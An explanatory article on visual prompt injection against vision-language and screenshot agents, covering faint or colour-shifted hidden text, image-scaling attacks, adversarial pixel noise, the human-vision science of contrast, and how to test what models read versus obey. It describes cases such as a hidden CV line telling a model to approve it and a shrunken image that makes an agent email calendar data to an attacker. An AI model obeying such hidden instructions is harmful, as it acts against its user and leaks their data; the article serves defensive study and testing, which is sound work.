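# Hidden text on the screen: why vision-language agents read what people cannot see, and how to defend them

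## How text on a screen can take over an agent

Visual prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that accept images as input. The attacker puts written instructions in an image's pixels, and the system follows them even though its user didn't give them. Sometimes the attacker makes the text too faint for a person to notice.

One of the first public demonstrations came on 14 October 2023, soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square and asked GPT-4V to read it. GPT-4V answered that it didn't know what the square said, and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora was holding a 10% off sale. The software developer Willison (2023) recounts in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* that Goodside had written instructions for both parts of that answer on the white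 square in off-white letters. Goodside's post, quoted by DailyAI, described the picture as "an unobtrusive image, for use as a web background".

GPT-4V is long out of date, so the episode doesn't show how often current models do the same. But the same idea later worked on Comet, an AI browser. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* reports that the security team at the browser company Brave steered Comet with imperceptible text in a screenshot.

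GPT-4V was a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that software has turned into lists of numbers. A component called the vision encoder typically cuts an image into small patches and turns them into similar lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the text tokens. The model can therefore read words in a picture without a separate transcription step, whether they are a caption, a button label or text a stranger has added to the background.

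### One cycle of a screenshot agent

A chatbot that mentions a sale does little harm. A screenshot agent can do more. It is a program in which a vision-language model looks at captures of a screen and chooses clicks, typing or tool calls. The developer guides of three large AI companies, OpenAI's *Computer use*, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and Google's *Computer use*, describe much the same cycle:

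1. The user types a task, for example to find the times of a train from Tokyo to Osaka.
2. A program around the model, which developers call the harness, captures the screen.
3. The harness sends the image and the task to the model.
4. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type. It may return several actions in one batch.
5. The harness carries out the action. OpenAI compares the harness to the hands on the keyboard and mouse.
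6. The harness captures the changed screen and sends the new image to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns no further action.

The train example comes from *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of five open-source phone agents. In the paper's version, the harness runs on a PC connected to the phone and draws numbered boxes around the buttons before passing the screenshot to the model. The loop also stops after an error it can't recover from or a maximum number of rounds.

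*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting injections in web agents, gives a compact notation for one step. The model π maps the user's prompt p, the history of the interaction h and the current screenshot x to the next action a:

a = π(p, h, x)

The attacker can't change p, but only needs to replace x with a capture x′ that looks much the same to a person and leads the model to take an action the attacker has chosen. Anyone who can put content on the screen, through a web page, an advertisement or an email, has some control over x.

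Agents differ in how much they depend on screenshots. Most phone agents work mainly from them, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026), a study of how such agents leak private information. Some also receive the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements and labels that an operating system or browser gives to screen readers. Agents also differ in how they act. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts instead of returning single clicks. The model still receives screenshots to check the result, including any text they contain.

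### Orders and material in one stream

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI system processes, so that the system follows them instead of its user. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives a standard example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. This is the form that matters for agents, because they spend most of their time processing material that other people wrote.

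The attack works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream. Older computer systems had the same problem. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, which let callers operate the switch by whistling into the phone. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Similarly, a programmer can send a database engine a command separately from user-supplied data, so that the engine never runs the data as a command.

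No one has found an equivalent for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and David C argues that nothing in this process inherently distinguishes an instruction from data. Developers can label the parts of the input and train models to give the user's words priority. Both help, but how much depends on the model. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell six models to treat an outside document as untrusted, and labeled where the document began and ended. They then planted a plain-text command in the document to add a marker to the answer. With the same labels, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 added the marker in about 2% of trials and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 94%.

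Willison calls language models "gullible" and says they have to stay that way because following instructions is what makes them useful. Anthropic warns, in a guide that covers its 2026 models, that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's. OpenAI tells developers that only direct instructions from the user count as permission. That is the right rule, but if a developer only writes it into the agent's prompt, it becomes more text in the same stream as everything else the model reads.

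### What changes when the words are pixels

The most practical difference is that many filters never receive the words. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Embedding Space*, point out that the usual defences against prompt injection, such as classifiers trained to detect instructions, examine text and not the pixels of an accompanying image. If the user's request is harmless and the instruction is in the picture, such a filter has nothing to detect. There are exceptions, such as the classifiers Anthropic runs over the screenshots that its computer-use tools return. Someone judging an agent should therefore ask what its filter takes as input before asking how accurate the filter is.

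A second difference is where the model holds the command. Liu and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one position in the input draws on others. They tested a command to add a code to the answer. When the command was plain text, blocking the positions that held it cut its success rate from 91% to zero. When it was part of a page image, blocking its region lowered the rate only from 53% to 47%, and the rate fell to zero only when they blocked the whole page. The vision encoder had already spread the command, including the code, across the tokens for the rest of the page. Other models may behave differently, but this result suggests that a defender can't count on cutting an instruction out of an image once the encoder has processed it.

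Putting a command in an image doesn't seem to make a model more likely to follow it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, all six models followed commands to add a marker or reformat the answer less often when the commands appeared in page images than in plain text. With OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, the rate for adding a marker dropped from 78% to zero. Images still matter because defenders inspect them less than text, and because they can contain words that the user doesn't see.

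### Hidden code and pixel noise

For a screenshot agent, hidden text is text in the image the model receives that a person looking at the display does not see. Hidden text that is on the display but too similar to its background for a person to notice is called faint text. Two other attacks are easily confused with hidden text.

Much of what people call hidden text reaches agents through a page's code or a file's text layer rather than through the screen. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections in September 2026 and hid instructions in it in several ways, including a block that the page's styling kept off the display and white letters on a white background. Saxton's agents used a text extractor instead of looking at the page. The extractor pulls words out of the code and ignores the styling, so both sets of instructions appeared as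 ordinary text beside the collection days. A PDF can also have a machine-readable text layer that differs from the printed page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed problems, an optional challenge and a sixth problem that existed only in the text layer, and both assistants solved the sixth.

An agent that works only from screenshots would have received none of this. A block that the browser doesn't draw produces no pixels, and letters in exactly the same white as their background can't be distinguished from it. GPT-4V could read Goodside's letters only because they were off-white. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of visual prompt injection, describes attacks through a page's code as ineffective against agents that rely on rendered screenshots. Conversely, an extractor that collects text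 from a page's code misses words that exist only as pixels in a picture, so agents that use both routes need checks on both.

The other related attack uses optimised pixel noise. The attacker adjusts many pixel values, step by step, until the model produces the desired output. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) did this to two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. The altered pictures kept their content, and the models still answered questions about them correctly while following the injected instruction. *AgentHijack* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. When a user asks for help installing a program and the agent visits a technical web page, a learned signal in one ordinary-looking image on that page can change the agent's next action.

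Such an image contains no readable words, even at higher contrast. Text-recognition software has nothing to find, so defences that look for writing don't work against it. Written words are easier for an attacker to use. Jica and colleagues note that models from many families follow text in images, and that the attacker needs no access to a model's internals.

### Can the model read it, and does it obey?

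Hidden text endangers an agent only if the model can read it and then does what it asks. "Read" and "obey" are shorthand for behaviour. The reading rate is the share of trials in which a model correctly reports the text in an image. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which a model or agent does what the injected text asks. If an attack works only through text the model has read, the two questions multiply:

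attack success rate = share of trials in which the model reads the text × share of those in which it obeys

The attack fails if the model is very unlikely to read the hidden text or very unlikely to act on it. An inability to read faint text may protect only the current model, since its successor may be able to read it. A model that reads the text but declines to act on it has some protection even if its vision improves.

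Liu and colleagues tested separately whether models could read commands and whether they obeyed them, using page images with the commands in ordinary legible type. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 91% of the commands to add a marker and carried out 38%. It transcribed 96% of the commands to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase and carried out none. GPT-5-nano transcribed about half of the commands to add a marker and obeyed none. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 77% of the replacement commands. So a model's ability to read an instruction is weak evidence that it will obey, and a model that resists one kind of command may still obey another.

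Another test used the same pages and changed only whether the user permitted the operation. When the user did, Gemini carried it out every time, so illegible print can't have caused the earlier failures.

Reading and obeying are harder to measure separately than the formula suggests. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen the replacement commands as plain text and asked it to transcribe them, it carried out the command in 89 of 90 cases, which counted as failed transcription. A low reading rate can therefore mean that the model obeyed the text instead of transcribing it. An agent can also start a malicious task and get stuck, so Cao and colleagues record separately whether it attempts the task and whether it completes it.

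### Why a watching user is a weak safeguard

A person watching the screen may catch a visible injection, since Cao and colleagues consider these typically easy for people to detect. But their benchmark assumes a user who delegates the task and doesn't supervise it, which is how people are likely to use a tool they bought to save time. There is no screen to watch in some set-ups, such as Anthropic's reference environment, which draws the desktop on a virtual display inside a container.

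Watching the screen closely doesn't help much against hidden text either. Zhang and colleagues explain that a phone screenshot copies the whole frame buffer, the memory that holds the picture for the display. The copy includes overlays too faint to notice and pixels behind the display's rounded corners. A user who watches every step sees an ordinary app until the agent does something odd, and by then it may be too late to stop the action. Users have even less time to react when the agent runs actions in batches. Anthropic cautions that a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn, and tells developers who use human confirmation to ask before each consequential action in the batch.

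OpenAI advises that an agent should stop and ask the user how to proceed when it finds suspicious content on the screen. This depends on the model recognising the text as suspicious. Because the user cannot see hidden text, the question is useful only if the agent quotes the text and gives its location. The user can still judge a proposed action, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account, without seeing the text that prompted it.

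## Why a model can read text that a person cannot see

A person sees the light from a screen, but a model receives the pixel values that software copied before the display turned them into light. A black letter drawn at 2% opacity on a white page illustrates the difference.

### How faint is 2% opacity?

When software draws a partly transparent layer, it mixes the two colours:

result = opacity × text colour + (1 − opacity) × background

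To draw a black letter at 2% opacity on a white background, the computer blends the two colours separately for red, green and blue, which most screens store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Black is 0 and white is 255, so each channel becomes 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 255 = 249.9, which rounds to 250. The letter is therefore a grey five levels below white.

Pixel values aren't proportional to light. Under sRGB, the usual colour standard for screens, a value of 250 gives about 95.6% as much light as 255, so the letter is about 4.4% dimmer than the page. Vision researchers often express such a difference as Michelson contrast, where L is the amount of light:

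contrast = (L of the lighter part − L of the darker part) / (L of the lighter part + L of the darker part)

For the letter this is 0.044 / 1.956, or about 2.25%. Web designers use a different measure, taken from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. They add 0.05 to both amounts of light to allow for reflections, then divide the larger by the smaller. The letter's ratio is about 1.04 to 1, and the guidelines recommend at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Black text on white needs an opacity of about 54% to reach that.

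| Opacity of black text on white | Pixel value | Loss of light | Michelson contrast | Accessibility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 252 | 2.7% | 1.35% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 2% | 250 | 4.4% | 2.25% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 5% | 242 | 11.2% | 5.94% | 1.12 to 1 |
| 20% | 204 | 39.6% | 24.70% | 1.61 to 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 21 to 1 |

### From the display to the eye

Room light reflects off the display and brightens the letter and the page equally, which lowers the contrast between them. The effect is small on a white page, where a reflection a tenth as bright as the page lowers the letter's contrast from 2.25% to about 2.0%, but it is large on a dark screen. White text at 2% opacity on black has a pixel value of 5 and emits only about 0.15% as much light as full white. Its contrast is about 7% if the reflection is 1% as bright as full white, and below 1% if the reflection is 10% as bright. A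 defender therefore can't judge how visible text is from its opacity alone.

The eye's optics blur the image slightly, and fine strokes lose more contrast than broad ones. *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (Campbell and Robson, 1968) reports the classic measurement of how much contrast people need. Observers looked at patterns of light and dark bars on a screen and adjusted the contrast until they could barely detect the bars. Campbell and Robson described the fineness of each pattern in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark bars that fit into one degree of the observer's view. For scale, a 9-point character seen from 30 cm spans about 0.6 degrees, according to *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility*.

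The contrast sensitivity function gives a person's sensitivity to bars of each fineness, where sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast the person can detect. In a field of view two degrees wide, Campbell and Robson found that sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree, where it was above 100, so observers detected bars with a contrast below 1%. Sensitivity fell steeply for finer bars and also declined for coarser ones.

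*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) links people's loss of fine detail to the eye's optics, and their weaker response to coarse patterns to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells dampen each other's signals. This dampening helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting.

The same paper gives 60 pixels per degree as typical for someone looking at an Ultra HD monitor, which lets us convert the curve to stroke widths. A stroke and an equally wide gap form one cycle. Strokes 8 pixels wide, as in a large heading, therefore correspond to about 4 cycles per degree, where people are most sensitive. Strokes 2 pixels wide correspond to 15 cycles per degree, well into the steep decline in sensitivity.

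One of Campbell and Robson's experiments shows how steeply contrast sensitivity falls as detail gets finer. A pattern of sharp-edged bars is a sum of smooth waves. The strongest has the same spacing as the bars, and the next is three times finer and a third as strong. At 8 cycles per degree, observers could tell sharp-edged bars from a smooth wave only when the contrast was about 40 times the detection threshold. The paper attributes this to the finer wave, at 24 cycles per degree, reaching its own threshold at that point. Because that wave is a third as strong, the threshold at 24 cycles per degree must be about 13 times higher than at 8. On the monitor above, these two frequencies correspond to strokes just over 1 pixel wide and just under 4 pixels wide, respectively.

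The experiment also shows that people need less contrast to detect a pattern than to make out its shape. A person may notice faint text on a page as a smudge at a contrast well below what they need to read it.

### Is text below 5% opacity invisible?

Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks on phone agents include nearly transparent overlays, cite Campbell and Robson for the claim that text below about 5% opacity falls under typical detection thresholds in normal viewing. But the 1968 experiments used bars rather than letters and measured contrast rather than opacity, and they don't support a single cutoff. Black text at 5% opacity on white has a contrast of 5.9%, several times what observers needed at their most sensitive. A heading with 8-pixel strokes would be above that threshold even at 2% opacity.

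*Impact of Glaucomatous Ganglion Cell Damage on Central Visual Function*, a review of how glaucoma affects vision, explains that large letters are visible at lower contrast than small ones because the visual system adds up contrast over an area. For small targets, the contrast needed is inversely proportional to the area (Ricco's law), so doubling a target's height and width cuts the contrast needed to a quarter. The benefit is smaller for larger targets.

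Reading speed is also fairly robust to low contrast. *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision on reading ability* (2026), a review of reading research, reports that people with normal vision read well until contrast falls to about 10% of the maximum, below which their speed drops quickly. It describes text at 5% contrast as potentially much harder to read, not as invisible.

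But Campbell and Robson's conditions were close to ideal. They tested themselves, so they knew what to look for. The pattern switched on and off about every second, which draws the eye, and the screen was bright. When they dimmed the screen to a ten-thousandth of its brightness, sensitivity dropped and the curve shifted towards coarser patterns. They also noted that people need more contrast when fewer than four cycles are visible, and a single thin letter has few. A user who is checking train times and isn't looking for faint writing will miss much that these observers would have seen.

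A pattern is harder for people to see on top of another pattern of similar fineness and orientation, an effect called contrast masking. Faint text is therefore harder to notice among ordinary paragraphs or over a textured photograph than on an empty page.

So the 5% figure may be reasonable for small type on an ordinary monitor, but it is wrong as a general rule. To find out whether users can see a particular piece of text, a defender has to test it at its actual size and on its actual background. Looking at the Campbell-Robson chart, in which a striped pattern gradually fades, is not a reliable substitute. In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) tested 170 people and found that the boundary they saw on the chart didn't match their measured sensitivity.

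### From the frame buffer to the language model

The model receives a screenshot copied from the frame buffer, so the display, the room's lighting and the user's eyesight don't affect it. The Android agents that Zhang and colleagues studied save screenshots as PNG files, which preserve every pixel value. In the file, a letter with a pixel value of 250 on a background of 255 keeps those values whether the user has dimmed the screen or is sitting in the sun.

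Next, the harness or the model provider's software may shrink the image, which can weaken faint text because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. If a stroke is one pixel wide and the software halves the image, each new pixel along the stroke mixes equal parts of 250 and 255, so only two or three of the five levels of difference remain. If the software shrinks the image to a fifth, about one level remains. A stroke 10 pixels wide keeps all five levels in its middle in both cases, so larger text helps the model as well as the person, though for different reasons.

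The software then rescales the pixel values to a range that suits the network. A common choice maps 0 to −1 and 255 to +1, which turns the five-level difference into about 0.04. The rescaling loses no information, since the same rule applies to every pixel.

Santillana (2026), in *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, describes the remaining steps for a small model that reads screenshots of security tools. In one version, the input is 384 × 384 pixels:

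1. The vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of 27 × 27 patches, each 14 pixels wide.
2. It turns each of the 729 patches into a list of 1,152 numbers, which also reflects the patch's surroundings.
3. A small network called a projector converts each list into 2,048 numbers, the same length that the language model uses for a word token.
4. The language model processes the 729 image tokens together with the text tokens.

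Larger models handle big images in different ways, but in many of them the encoder processes every patch of the image, including the margins and corners where a user seldom looks.

### Why five grey levels can be enough

In a photograph of a white wall, camera noise can shift neighbouring pixels by several brightness levels, so one pixel that is five levels darker means little. A computer-drawn white page has no noise, so every background pixel is exactly 255 and any darker pixel belongs to something else on the page. A short program could recover a faint letter perfectly by marking every pixel below 255, even if the letter were only one level darker than the background.

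The model's advantage over a person shrinks when faint text lies over a photograph or when the harness compresses the screenshot in a format such as JPEG, which alters pixel values. The model may keep some of it, because each stroke covers many pixels and averaging over them reduces the noise. If noise typically shifts each pixel independently by five levels, averaging over 100 pixels cuts the error to half a level.

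However, a neural network isn't a program that marks every pixel below 255. The information is in the input, but the network has to have learned to use it. The arithmetic of the encoder's first step shows why that isn't guaranteed. Let b stand for the pixel values of a blank patch and d for the change that solid black text would make. Faint text with opacity α produces b + αd. The first step multiplies the pixel values by a table of learned weights, W, and gives:

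W(b + αd) = Wb + αWd

At 2% opacity, a letter produces the same pattern in the encoder's numbers as solid text, but at one-fiftieth of the strength. Later steps may amplify that pattern, or the rest of the signal may mask it.

Layer normalisation, which many encoders apply repeatedly, could amplify the faint signal. It subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the list's spread. If the list contained only the letter's signal, normalisation would almost completely cancel the factor of a fiftieth, and later layers would receive nearly the same input for faint text as for solid text. In practice the list also carries the background and the patch's position, so the amplification depends on how much of those the network has already removed.

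Training could also help models read faint text. Developers often vary the brightness and contrast of training images at random, which trains a network to recognise the same shape whether it is faint or distinct. Training on documents also exposes it to watermarks, faded receipts and pale grey captions, which it must transcribe correctly however light the ink is.

Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from how the models work. Experiments on contrast have given mixed results:

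- Cai and colleagues tested 45 image encoders on simple striped and noisy patterns and measured how much an encoder's output changed when a faint pattern replaced a plain grey field. The encoders tended to be less sensitive to low contrast than people are. Some registered no difference for most patterns near the human threshold.
- Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked eight small open models whether they could see a pattern in an image. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. None matched the human curve. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, so they partly reflect how readily a model says yes.
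- Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, asked four older open models to read single words in grey on white. Accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of contrast, and the position of that range depended on the model and the font size.

These results show that a model can receive every pixel of an image without detecting everything in it. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, nearly always read a sentence at 2% opacity. The most likely explanation is that reading and pattern detection depend on different training. Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders respond poorly to barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds because natural photographs contain few of them. Documents and screenshots, however, contain plenty of light text on plain backgrounds. The experiments also used different models, mostly large commercial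 systems in Zhang and colleagues' tests and encoders or small open models in the others.

Santillana's work supports the view that an encoder's training matters more than the number of pixels it gets, although the test used ordinary legible text. With one encoder, the model never correctly read an eight-digit memory address in a screenshot. Santillana replaced it with an encoder that its developers had trained at its working resolution, and the model read 81% of the addresses exactly. It did so even though the new encoder compressed 787 source pixels into each token, compared with 270 in an earlier failed attempt that cut the screenshot into tiles. This was a single training run on synthetic screenshots, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

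Contrast charts are therefore a poor substitute for testing with text when choosing a model. A new version could also read fainter text than the last one because its developers added more documents to the training data, without intending to change how it handles contrast.

### Colour

People see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness, because the eye has too few colour-sensitive cells, or cones, to resolve equally fine differences in hue. Small letters that differ from their background in hue but not in brightness are therefore hard for a person to see, even when large blocks of the same two colours are easy to tell apart. Image and video formats store colour at lower resolution than brightness for the same reason.

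A model receives red, green and blue as three full grids of numbers, so a five-level difference in one grid is as exact as a difference in all three. Suppose the letter on the white page is five levels lower only in blue. In sRGB, blue contributes about 7% of the light of white, so the letter is only about 0.3% dimmer than the page. Its brightness contrast is about 0.16%, whereas the same five levels in all three channels gave 2.25%. For a person, most of the brightness difference is gone, and the slight yellow tint that remains is hard to see in thin strokes.

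Tinted text can't be as bright as a pure white background, because white already has the maximum value in every channel and any tint makes it darker. On a mid-grey or coloured background, tinted text can match the background's brightness because a change in one channel can offset a change in another.

Cai and colleagues found some evidence that encoders don't share the human weakness in seeing fine colour patterns. When they switched from brightness patterns to colour patterns, human sensitivity shifted towards coarser patterns, but the encoders' sensitivity did not. The encoders' responses to colour were also less regular, so this doesn't mean that every encoder handles colour well.

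Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with text by converting images to a format that stores brightness separately from two colour channels, then changing only one colour channel. Five of the six models needed a difference of one to three levels out of 255 to extract the text at least once. The exception was AutoGLM-9B, a compact model for phone agents, which needed 11 to 15 levels to read the text every time. Zhang and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible to people. That is plausible for small letters and small differences, but as with opacity, whether people notice the text would depend on its size and background.

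A defender who converts screenshots to greyscale before checking them could therefore remove the colour difference that lets the model read the hidden text. The model would still receive the colour version.

### Text that people read and models miss

People can also read some text that models often misread. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) describes experiments with characters that researchers cut up, overlapped or otherwise distorted. People still read them easily, but leading models that were nearly perfect on clean text often gave unrelated answers.

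Models also struggle with very small text. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of models reading illegible text, found that most of the commercial models it tested read at least 90% of characters correctly in clean digital text down to a height of about 5 pixels. At 4 pixels, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 27% of characters right. In real-world images, where blur and uneven lighting interfere, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels.

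At 60 pixels per degree, 5 pixels is a twelfth of a degree, the height of the smallest letters that a person with standard 20/20 vision can read. So for clean, solid text on such a monitor, the better models and a user with 20/20 vision have about the same limit. The models' advantage with hidden text comes more from contrast and colour than from size. Users can also lean in or zoom, while a model has to read the text at whatever size the harness sends.

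GPT-4o, an older model, needed about 7 pixels in the same study. That fits an earlier result. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) showed models harmful requests as black text on white. Of 50 requests that GPT-4o didn't carry out at 6 pixels, it failed to read 35 and refused only 10. Someone who looked only at the success rate could have mistaken the reading failures for refusals.

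Long strings without redundancy are harder still to read, because each extra character adds another chance of error. In Santillana's tests of the weaker encoder, a probe could identify each digit of an address about 61% of the time, so the chance of getting all eight right was about 0.61⁸, or 2%. A model can miss a few letters of an ordinary sentence and still understand it, but a hidden account number or web address is useful to an attacker only if the model reads every character correctly.

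### When the model gets a different image

In the cases so far, the person and the model received the same picture, but resizing can give them different ones. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contained two texts in the same place, one in thin sharp outlines and one in soft shading. They showed each image at two sizes to people and to six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

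| Exact readings | Outlined text, 512 × 512 | Shaded text, 512 × 512 | Outlined text, 64 × 64 | Shaded text, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, people read both texts, but the models almost never read the shaded one, even when the prompt explained where to look. At the smaller size, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text about as well as people did. Only ten people took part and the images used a single style of lettering, but all six models showed the effect. A model's answer about what an image contains may therefore hold only for the size at which it received the image. A security check that examines the full-size screenshot can miss text that the agent's model reads in a shrunken copy.

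Attackers can design images to exploit this. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) presents pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when software shrinks them. The software calculates each new pixel from several old ones and typically gives some more weight than others. An attacker who knows which pixels get the most weight can adjust them to change the small version a lot and the large one very little. The security firm demonstrated the attack on several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In the command-line example, the user uploaded a picture and the system sent their calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool had no preview, and its settings let it act without asking the user.

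Unlike faint text, these instructions are invisible in the full-size picture no matter how closely a user looks, because the words form only when the software shrinks the picture. Trail of Bits therefore recommends avoiding downscaling and always showing users the image that the model receives.

The attack is probably harder against a screenshot agent than against a chatbot that accepts uploads. The browser first draws the picture at a size that depends on the web page and the display, and the harness may then shrink the whole screenshot. The attacker would have to predict both steps, although that may be easy for a widely used agent with a fixed screen size.

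*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful if a model reports the planted text at 64 × 64 pixels but not at 512 × 512. The paper explicitly describes this as a measure of disagreement between a model's answers and makes no claim about human vision, so a successful attack doesn't prove that people can't see the text.

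### Text in plain view

Users miss some text that is perfectly visible. They look at the button they are about to press or the message they are reading, and may never look at small print in the page footer. In one attack, Zhang and colleagues overlaid text at 20% opacity, which they describe as inconspicuous during a brief look. Black text at that opacity on white has a contrast of about 25%, well within the range that people read comfortably. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low-opacity overlays "remain faintly visible upon close inspection".

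A model that can read faint text may still give more weight to darker text beside it. Ide and colleagues printed one wrong answer in black and gradually faded the rest of the passage. IDEFICS2-8B, one of the older open models, included the wrong answer in 24% of its responses when the surrounding text was nearly black and in 36% when it was nearly white. Qwen2-VL-7B did so in only 4% to 6%.

Whether a person notices hidden text depends on their task as much as on the pixels. People who know that a screenshot contains hidden text will search the margins, tilt the display and find writing they would have overlooked while booking a train. An experiment that asks people to look for hidden text measures what they can see, which is closer to what a security reviewer could achieve. Giving them ordinary work to do measures what they notice, which is the relevant figure for an agent's user.

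## Testing what models read and people miss

To show that text is hidden, a tester has to measure both how often the model reads it and how often people notice it, using the same images. Zhang and colleagues tested faint text in the most detail, but they measured only how often the model read it.

### How to run a reading test

The hidden words shouldn't ask for anything, because a model may carry out an instruction instead of transcribing it. Qwen3-VL-8B did this with typed commands in the study by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

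The words should also be hard to guess, because a language model that makes out half of a common sentence may fill in the rest. Unrelated words, such as "copper lantern Tuesday", make this much harder, and using new words in each trial shows whether the result depends on particular letters. A second test with random digits shows whether the model could read a hidden account number.

The tester then draws the words onto real screenshots from the apps or websites the agent will use. The screenshots should go through the agent's own harness, so that the model receives them at the usual size and compression. Four properties need to vary:

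- Opacity, from solid text down to the level at which the model fails. If the model misses solid text, faintness isn't the cause.
- Colour, including text that differs from its background mainly in hue.
- Size, from small print to large headings.
- Background, such as a plain white page, a dark screen, a page of writing and a photograph.

Five opacities, three colours, three sizes and four backgrounds make 180 combinations. Testing each one 20 times takes 3,600 requests to the model, which a script can send unattended. That is too many trials for human participants, so they should be tested mainly on the faintest text that the model still reads reliably.

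A test should include some screenshots with no hidden text, to catch models that invent it. İncidelen and colleagues saw models do this with images that each held an outlined text and a soft-shaded text in the same place. When the prompt explained that there were two texts, Gemini 3.6 Flash's average rose from 1.02 to 1.87 answers per full-size image, but it got only 0.7% of the shaded texts right. Across the models, most second answers had nothing to do with the real text, although the prompt told the models not to guess.

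The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model reads. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna read 80.3% of the outlined texts when the prompt only asked for a transcription and 99.7% when it described the two layers. A tester who used only the first prompt would have underestimated the model. An agent in normal use gets neither prompt, so it's also worth giving it an ordinary request, such as summarising the screen, and checking whether the hidden words appear in the answer.

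People should see the same screenshots on the kind of device the agent's users have, and the tester should record the brightness, room lighting and viewing distance. Each participant first does an ordinary task, such as finding a train time, and then says whether anything on the screen looked odd. The tester mentions hidden text only after that, and asks them to search for it. This separates what users notice from what they can find when they look. Some participants should get screenshots with no hidden text, since people also report faint marks that aren't there.

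Researchers can ask each person only once whether they noticed the hidden text, because anyone who has heard the question will start looking for it. So 20 observations require 20 people, while a model can provide 20 in a minute. This may be one reason researchers often skip testing people.

### How faint text can be before models miss it

In an opacity test published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues used an Android app to draw the sentence "This is a line of text" over the phone's screen at opacities from 2% to 20%. They ran 20 trials for each of six models at each opacity and recorded whether the model extracted the sentence from the screenshot.

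| Model | 2% opacity | 5% | 8% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GLM-4V | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
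| AutoGLM-Phone | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The models read the sentence in 596 of 600 trials. This is a reading rate, but readers could easily mistake it for an attack success rate because Zhang and colleagues list the experiment among their attacks and count each extraction as a success. The sentence contained no instruction, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would follow hidden instructions.

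The 9-billion-parameter AutoGLM-Phone accounts for three of the four failures. Its size may be the reason, but its developers also optimised it mainly for Chinese, and the sentence was in English. One model isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

The experiment was narrower than the design above because it used a single, easily guessed sentence. Repeating the test 20 times shows how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but not how well the model reads other wording, typefaces or backgrounds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

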